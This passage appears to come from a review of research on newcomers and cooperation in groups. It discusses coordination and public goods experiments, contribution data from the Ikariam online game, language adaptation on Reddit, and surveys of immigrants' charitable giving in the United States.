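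In groups that had done badly before the swap, by contrast, members expected the newcomers to choose higher numbers than their remaining old partner would when there were no records. McCarter and Sheremeta relate this to the "black-sheep effect", the tendency to judge a failing member of one's own group more harshly than an outsider. A simpler explanation may be that participants saw only the lowest choice in their group, so after a bad run they knew that somebody had let them down, and it could have been the partner who stayed. They had no such evidence against the newcomers. The category of groups that did badly is also broad, since it includes every group whose average choice was below a perfect 7.

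This is a coordination game, in which players earn more by matching the others. If the other three choose 7, a player earns most by choosing 7 too, so nobody is tempted to defect. The experiment shows that newcomers can unsettle people who would all prefer to cooperate, but it can't show what happens when a newcomer profits from exploiting them. The game most resembles the repeated prisoner's dilemma with tit for tat, where cooperating also earns a player more once enough others cooperate.

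### Growing a coordinated group

Large groups nearly always fail at this game. Suppose a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is then worthwhile only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above one half. With one partner, that partner has to be more than 50% likely to choose 7. With three partners, each has to be about 79% likely to choose it, and with eleven, about 94%.

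Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, tested whether a large group could succeed if it started small. Two people played for five or six periods, then others joined, almost always one at a time, until there were twelve. In nine sessions, the newcomers had seen the group's lowest choice in every earlier period, and everyone knew this. In three sessions, the newcomers waited in another room and knew nothing about the earlier play. Five other groups had twelve members from the start.

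The lowest choice fell to 1 in all five groups that started large. It also fell to 1 in all three groups with uninformed newcomers by the time they had eight members. Nine groups had informed newcomers. In their first period with twelve members, the lowest choice was 7 in three groups, 1 in another three, and 5, 4 and 3 in one group each.

Growth was therefore risky even when newcomers knew the group's history. In one session, after the lowest choice had dropped several times when someone joined, members began to lower their own choices in anticipation. When each session is counted as one observation, the evidence that informed growth did better than the other two conditions is only suggestive. Weber also didn't compare slow growth with fast growth in this experiment. Some evidence on speed comes from a separate experiment in which four participants acted as managers and chose the growth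 rate. All four expanded too quickly at first, and two then started over and succeeded with slower growth.

In these groups, newcomers adopted what the existing members were doing, and informed newcomers did so far more reliably. In most of the models, newcomers have no such knowledge before they arrive. *Efficient Large-Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation* describes a similar process in an experiment where groups could merge and members could leave. Small groups established a norm of maximum effort, and initial doubters eventually followed it.

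Newcomers can also arrive with bad habits. In another coordination game, Salmon and Weber (2017), in *Maintaining Efficiency while Integrating Entrants from Lower Performing Groups*, created one successful group and one unsuccessful group, then let people move into the successful one. Either admitting one person per period or requiring an entry exam could maintain successful coordination, though for different reasons. The finding supports the idea that a limited inflow is safer, but only for newcomers who have no lasting reason to defect.

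### Joining a group with sanctions

In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) had 84 people play a public goods game in which players had an incentive to defect. They played in seven groups of twelve for thirty rounds. At the start of each round, everyone chose between two communities. In both, members could contribute up to 20 tokens, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. In one community, members could also sanction each other by giving up a token to add one token to another member's earnings or take away three.

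| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people, first round | 37% | 63% |
| Average contribution, first round | 13.0 | 7.2 |
| Average earnings, first round | 39.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of people, last round | 93% | 7% |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Average earnings, last round | 51.4 | 41.9 |

The people who moved must have changed their behaviour. Thirty-one people chose the sanctioning community in the first round and 78 in the last, so at least 47 of its final members had started in the other community. Even if all the original members contributed the full 20 tokens at the end, the movers must have averaged almost 19 tokens. The sanctioning community can't have succeeded merely by attracting people who were already generous, because nearly everyone joined it.

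This agrees only partly with the assumption that people copy whatever earns more. In a community of twelve, a contributor gets back 0.13 of each token, but punishment can make holding tokens back more expensive than contributing them. Contributing may therefore have earned the newcomers more. But members of the sanctioning community earned less on average than members of the other community until about the fifth round. If people had joined whichever community was earning more, the sanctioning community would have emptied before its earnings could rise.

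Members couldn't recognise one another from round to round, so they could punish low contributors but couldn't single out newcomers. Some of the simulations, by contrast, use rules based on newness.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries. The result met all their criteria for a successful replication in five of the seven laboratories. In Oxford, only 64% of people chose sanctions in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw the sanctioning community didn't earn significantly more than the community without sanctions. Contributions were much higher with sanctions in all seven laboratories, although they reached only about 11 tokens in Valencia.

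*Cooperation between newcomers and incumbents* (Otten, Buskens and colleagues, 2021) also used a public goods game with punishment, but varied whether newcomers and existing members disagreed about how much to contribute. Disagreement made people identify less with their group and made a shared norm less likely but, to the researchers' surprise, did not reduce cooperation. People punished low-contributing newcomers in particular, and these newcomers then raised their contributions to the existing members' standard. *Social norm dynamics and cooperation in changing groups* (Otten, Buskens and colleagues), a review of the small literature on the topic, likewise concludes that newcomers cooperate less at first and adjust over time, without necessarily coming to identify with the group.

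### Slow and fast entry without punishment

When members can't punish anyone, the speed of entry may matter more. In *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry* (2014), Ranehill, Schneider and Weber studied this with 252 students in sets of six. After one round of a public goods game, the two highest contributors in each set formed one group and the remaining four formed another. Over the next ten periods, the pairs contributed 15.9 of their 20 tokens on average, and the groups of four contributed 5.4.

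The researchers then announced that the four would join the pair. Under fast entry, all four joined in period 15. Under slow entry, one of the four, chosen at random, joined every second period, and the last arrived in period 21. The multiplication factor rose from 1.3 for two people to 2 for six, so everyone could gain from growth if people kept contributing. But each contributor's own return per token fell from 0.66 in a pair to 0.33 in a group of six.

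| Average contribution | Fast entry | Slow entry |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair before the announcement (periods 7–11) | 13.9 | 16.1 |
| Original pair after the announcement, before anyone moved (12–14) | 10.0 | 15.5 |
| Newcomers once all had arrived (21–26) | 4.8 | 8.9 |
| All six people (21–26) | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| All six people (27–36) | 3.4 | 6.7 |

Cooperation was higher after slow entry than after fast entry, although the statistical evidence is moderate, with only 14 sets of six per condition. Cooperation still declined under slow entry, so slow entry mostly delayed the loss rather than preventing it. Slow growth raised the original members' earnings from 25.2 to 28.1 per period, while under fast entry their earnings fell slightly, from 24.7 to 23.9.

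Most of the difference among the original members appeared before anyone had joined. They had no newcomer to copy, so they must have been reacting to what they expected. The models' imitation rule can't produce such a reaction. It also doesn't easily explain why newcomers contributed more after they moved, since lower contributors always earned more within a group. Participants saw only average contributions, so they couldn't have copied the highest earner. Ranehill and colleagues explain the pattern by "conditional cooperation", a willingness to contribute if others are likely to do the same. They simulated their experiment using the measured preferences and beliefs of 140 people from an earlier study. Slow entry led to higher contributions in 579 of 1,000 runs and lower ones in 355.

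This supports models such as Gomez Portillo's, in which slow growth gives defecting newcomers time to change. It doesn't test the peak at moderate arrival rates that Lütz and colleagues found, because both conditions brought in four newcomers and none of them was an efficient cooperator.

In a third condition, the members of the cooperative group voted on how many people to admit. Six of the fourteen groups stopped at three members, and only three groups admitted everyone. Groups of three contributed 15.4 tokens on average and groups of six only 2.8, partly because the most cooperative groups were the least willing to grow. Members who had just been admitted voted to let in someone else 16% of the time, compared with 41% for the original members. Average earnings were no higher than under fast entry, because most groups missed the gains from being larger.

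In *Growing Cooperation*, Kirchsteiger, Lenaerts and Suchon (2025) had pairs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma merge into groups of four and then of eight. The resulting groups cooperated more than groups that started with eight members, although cooperation fell as the groups grew. In an earlier version of the paper, Suchon, Kirchsteiger and Lenaerts reported that most of the fall came at the first merger, when people also switched from a fixed partner to changing ones. The change of partners may therefore have reduced cooperation more than the newcomers did.

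### Cooperators who join defectors

None of these experiments placed a few cooperators in an established group of defectors. Salmon and Weber's newcomers came from the less successful group, Ranehill and colleagues' newcomers came from the less cooperative one, and participants in Gürerk and colleagues' experiment left a community of low contributors to join high contributors. The assumption that a few cooperative newcomers can lead defecting residents to cooperate, as in Miller and Knowles's simulations, therefore remains untested. So does the idea that residents will imitate newcomers whose success comes from a skill that residents can't acquire.

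The fast-entry treatment in Ranehill and colleagues' experiment comes closest to having cooperators join a less cooperative group, because it suddenly put two cooperators together with four people who had contributed little. The four raised their contributions by about 2.6 tokens, but the pair lowered theirs by about 1.8, and by the last ten periods the average contribution of all six had fallen to 3.4 tokens. This casts doubt on the idea that good examples spread. But the four knew they were joining a more cooperative group, and the pair knew they were about to be outnumbered, so the reactions might differ if the cooperators had moved instead.

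Researchers could test this by moving the pair into the group of four, together in some sessions and one at a time in others. Miller and Knowles's simulations suggest that the two would have more influence if they arrived together. If so, fast entry would be better for cooperation when the newcomers are cooperators, even though slow entry is better when they are not.

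## Data on newcomers in online games and countries

Settling into a community takes months or years, far longer than a laboratory session. Online games record what players do over months, and household surveys include immigrants who arrived decades ago. The drawback is that nobody assigns these newcomers to their groups at random.

### A shared sawmill

In Ikariam, an online strategy game, each player runs a town on an island with room for 17 players. *Human cooperation in changing groups in a large-scale public goods game* (Otten, Frey and colleagues, 2022) followed about 135,000 players on about 11,300 islands for most of a year. The players used game servers in Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Greece and Turkey. The data cover 28 periods of about two weeks each and include about 1.5 million contribution decisions and 234,000 changes in membership.

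The main public good on an island is its sawmill, which gives every player wood at the same hourly rate. Each player gets 30 units an hour at first and 38 once the players have together put 394 units into the sawmill. Further improvements follow in steps, and all of them are permanent. Ikariam players use the word "leeching" for spending all your wood on your own town while still getting the full rate.

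This differs in two ways from the public goods game in the models. An additional player doesn't reduce anybody's share, because everyone receives the full hourly rate. Early improvements are also very cheap. A player who paid for the first one alone would get the 394 units back in about 49 hours, so contributing can be worthwhile even if nobody else does. The temptation to let others pay grows as improvements become more expensive.

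Otten and colleagues measured cooperation as the percentage of available resources that a player contributed. A player counted as a newcomer in their first period on an island and as an incumbent afterwards. Players can have towns on up to 12 islands, so the same person may be a newcomer on one and an incumbent on another. Otten and colleagues could therefore compare the same person's contributions in both roles, which rules out the explanation that newcomers are simply less generous people.

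Players contributed 14% of their resources as newcomers and 32% as incumbents. Their contributions rose steadily with time on the island and levelled off at about 40% after ten periods.

Otten and colleagues found that an island's average contribution was 2.72 percentage points lower for each additional newcomer, but the average among incumbents was only 0.33 points lower. Most of the decline therefore comes from including the newcomers in the average. An island had about eight players on average, and if one of eight contributes 14% instead of 32%, the average falls by 2.3 points without anyone changing their behaviour. The incumbents' slightly lower contributions account for another 0.3 points.

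The incumbents reacted only slightly, whereas the original members of Ranehill and colleagues' fast-entry groups contributed less even before anyone joined them, possibly because group growth reduced each contributor's own return in the experiment but doesn't in Ikariam.

### Holding back or proving oneself

Otten and colleagues tested two opposed predictions. One is that newcomers contribute less at first because they have no history with the incumbents, care less about the group and don't yet know or accept its norms. Their contributions should then rise over time. The other is that newcomers contribute more at first because the incumbents are watching them and they have to show their worth. Their contributions should then fall once the group has accepted them.

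The results clearly fit the prediction that newcomers contribute less at first and then catch up. However, newcomers in Ikariam have little reason to prove themselves. Incumbents can see what everyone contributes, but they have no say in who joins and can't expel anyone.

Why contributions rise is less clear. Acquaintance seems to matter little, since newcomers who already knew incumbents from other islands contributed only slightly more. Norms may play a part, because incumbents' contributions correlated more closely with those of the rest of the island (0.21) than newcomers' did (0.13), but both correlations are weak.

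Incentives explain much of the gap between newcomers and incumbents. A newcomer's town is small, so it has fewer resources and less use for a good sawmill. When Otten and colleagues compared players whose towns were equally developed, the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. It was also about 9 points on islands with the least developed sawmills, where even a small contribution makes a difference.

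### Groups that choose their members

Newcomers have more reason to make a good impression when a group can turn them away. In the social network game Girl Friend BETA, players apply to join groups of up to 50, and an administrator decides whether to accept them. *Lightweight Interactions for Reciprocal Cooperation in a Social Network Game* (Takano, Wada and Fukuda, 2016) compared newcomers' first 48 hours in a group with a 48-hour period for existing members, using a sample of 80,880 relationships between players.

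The form of help in the study doesn't create a prisoner's dilemma. Two players do worst if neither helps, and they can't both help at once, so they do best by taking turns.

Players' messages to each other also predicted how much they helped, even though messages were free to send and could have been empty talk. Each direct message from a newcomer was associated with about 13% more help given by that newcomer, compared with 1% for existing members. Each act of help by a newcomer was associated with about 18% more help received, compared with 11% for an existing member.

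Takano and colleagues also conclude that newcomers cooperated more than existing members, but the estimate they cite is for help received, not help given. It is also implausibly large, since it implies that a newcomer who had neither helped nor written to anyone would receive about 140 times as much help as an existing member who had done neither. The study is better evidence that friendly messages and mutual help occur together than that newcomers are unusually generous.

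### Who adapts to whom

Newcomers might also change the groups they join. *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* (Koshy, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examined this using the language of about 84,000 people in 112 Reddit communities. It compared three statistical models. In the first, everyone writes in the style of the community they have joined. In the second, people keep the styles of their earlier communities. The third allows a mixture of the two.

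The mixture predicted people's comments only modestly better than full conformity did, but both were far better than the model in which people keep their old styles. Long-standing members used more of the community's own language than newcomers did.

People give up nothing by writing like everybody else, so they may conform more easily in language than in contributions to a public good. The result also doesn't show that existing members copy newcomers. In Koshy and colleagues' model, a community's language can change simply because its new members write differently, just as newcomers in Ikariam lower the average without changing what existing players do.

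Otten's thesis *Cooperation in changing groups* (2023) combines laboratory experiments, an online game and a field experiment. Otten found that newcomers largely conform to existing members over time. They are also punished more for breaking norms and have less influence on how the group provides its public goods. Newcomers therefore resemble the less influential players in Szabó and Szolnoki's simulations, whom others rarely copy.

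The review of changing groups by Otten and colleagues fits this pattern, but they also point out that data on whole groups are limited. Before the Ikariam study, public goods experiments with changing groups typically had 100 to 300 participants, in groups of two to six.

### Immigrants' giving in the United States

Charities provide public goods that people can use without donating, so donations are one way to test whether immigrants free ride. The working paper *Do Immigrants Free Ride More Than Natives?* (Osili and Xie, 2007) used a national household survey from 2001 and counted a household as immigrant if its head or the head's spouse was born abroad. It preceded *Do Immigrants and Their Children Free Ride More Than Natives?* (2009).

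Immigrant households gave less, but they also had lower average incomes, about $43,000 a year compared with $62,000 for non-immigrant households. Osili and Xie therefore controlled for long-run income, the tax treatment of donations, age, education, family size, race, religion, region and several other characteristics.

| | Immigrant households | Native-born households | Immigrants compared with similar natives |
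|---|---|---|---|
| Gave money to charity | 43% | 66% | 0.5 percentage points lower, not significant |
| Gave money to people outside the household | 18% | 10% | 7.3 points higher |
| Received help from non-government sources | 2% | 3% | 0.6 points lower |

The exception was volunteering, which immigrant households were 8.6 percentage points less likely to do than similar native-born households. The gap narrowed with time in the country and was no longer significant after 20 years. In a second survey, with 5,773 immigrant households, the gap in likelihood also narrowed, but immigrants volunteered fewer hours no matter how long they had lived in the country.

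The finding on donations is also less certain for how much people gave than for whether they gave. When Osili and Xie added controls for wealth and yearly income, immigrants gave significantly less money than similar natives, though they again found no significant difference when they used a different statistical method. The children of immigrants did not differ significantly from other native-born Americans in the money or time they gave or the help they received.

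*Immigrant assimilation and charitable giving* (Osili and Du, 2005), an earlier analysis of the same household survey, also found signs of convergence in donations. Immigrants who had arrived within the past ten years were less likely to donate than those who had arrived more than thirty years ago, although the statistical evidence is weak. Immigrants were also less likely than similar natives to support non-religious charities and more likely to support international ones.

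Osili and Du estimated how much of the raw gap in donating between immigrants and natives, 23 percentage points in their sample, comes from differences in characteristics such as income and education. These differences explain over 90% of the gap if the characteristics are assumed to affect giving as they do among natives, but only about 40% if they are assumed to affect it as they do among immigrants. So whether immigrants give as much as "similar" natives depends partly on which group's behaviour is used as the standard.

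Immigrants play a larger role in supporting people outside the household, often relatives, but this difference doesn't show up in donations to charity. A study that counted only donations would miss much of what immigrants do for others. Researchers studying one town's public goods, however, might reasonably ignore money sent abroad.

### Who joins and who stays

Surveys like these cover immigrants at a single point in time, so those who have lived in the country for 20 years are different people from the recent arrivals, and may have come from different places and for different reasons. Osili and Xie acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of time in the country from differences between earlier and later arrivals.

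Departures can also look like adaptation. Suppose 100 immigrants arrive, 40 of them donate, and nobody ever changes their habits. If half of the 60 who don't donate return home within 20 years and all the donors stay, then 40 of the remaining 70 donate, and the share of donors has risen from 40% to 57%.

The Ikariam study largely avoids this problem by following the same players over time. But players choose their islands and generally prefer those with good sawmills, where further improvements take a lot of resources. Contributions there might therefore be low even without newcomers. Otten and colleagues compared each island with itself at other times and controlled for the level of the public goods, and the association with newcomers remained.

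Departures are harder to rule out as an explanation. Over the whole period, islands with many arrivals almost always had many departures too (correlation 0.97), since newcomers need vacant places. People losing interest in the game may stop contributing before they quit, and newcomers then take their places. Within single periods, arrivals and departures were less closely linked, and lower contributions were associated mostly with arrivals.

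Moves between groups can also sort people by how cooperative they are. *Environmentally Driven Migration in a Social Network Game* reports that cooperators and defectors became and stayed separated because players moved in response to their surroundings. Newcomers to a cooperative group may therefore be cooperative because cooperative players tend to move there, even if the group has no influence on them. Random replacement, as in the experiment by McCarter and Sheremeta, rules out this explanation.

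### How realistic are defecting newcomers?

Many of the models assume that a large share of newcomers defect. The share is a fifth in many of Jeong and Yu's simulations, half in those of Lütz and colleagues, and 100% in Gomez Portillo's. The Ikariam data give this assumption some support, since newcomers contribute less than half as much as incumbents. The American data give it much weaker support, since immigrants volunteered less but were about as likely to donate as similar natives and less likely to receive charitable help.

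Gomez Portillo's assumption that newcomers start as defectors and can later convert comes closest to what happens in Ikariam. Marginalization, in which newcomers never change, fits poorly. Most models also assume that newcomers arrive with a strategy, but in Ikariam the norms on a player's other islands had little bearing on what the player contributed on a new one. Low contributions seem to go with being new, partly because newcomers have less to gain from contributing. Pin and Rogers's model, in which newcomers choose their behaviour based on their circumstances, allows for this more easily than models with fixed types.

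The data don't show whether newcomers learn by copying successful people. Incumbents in Ikariam have better-developed towns and contribute more, so a newcomer who copied the most successful players would contribute more over time. But a newcomer who followed the island's norms or responded to the needs of a growing town would also contribute more over time.

A newcomer who contributes little can also do less harm than in many of the models if newcomers don't compete with residents for space. If eight incumbents each contribute 32% of their wood and a ninth player joins and contributes 14%, the average falls to 30%, but the sawmill receives more wood and every incumbent benefits. In the model of Lütz and colleagues, a newcomer takes up a site that a resident's child could have filled, so the same low contribution can hurt the community.
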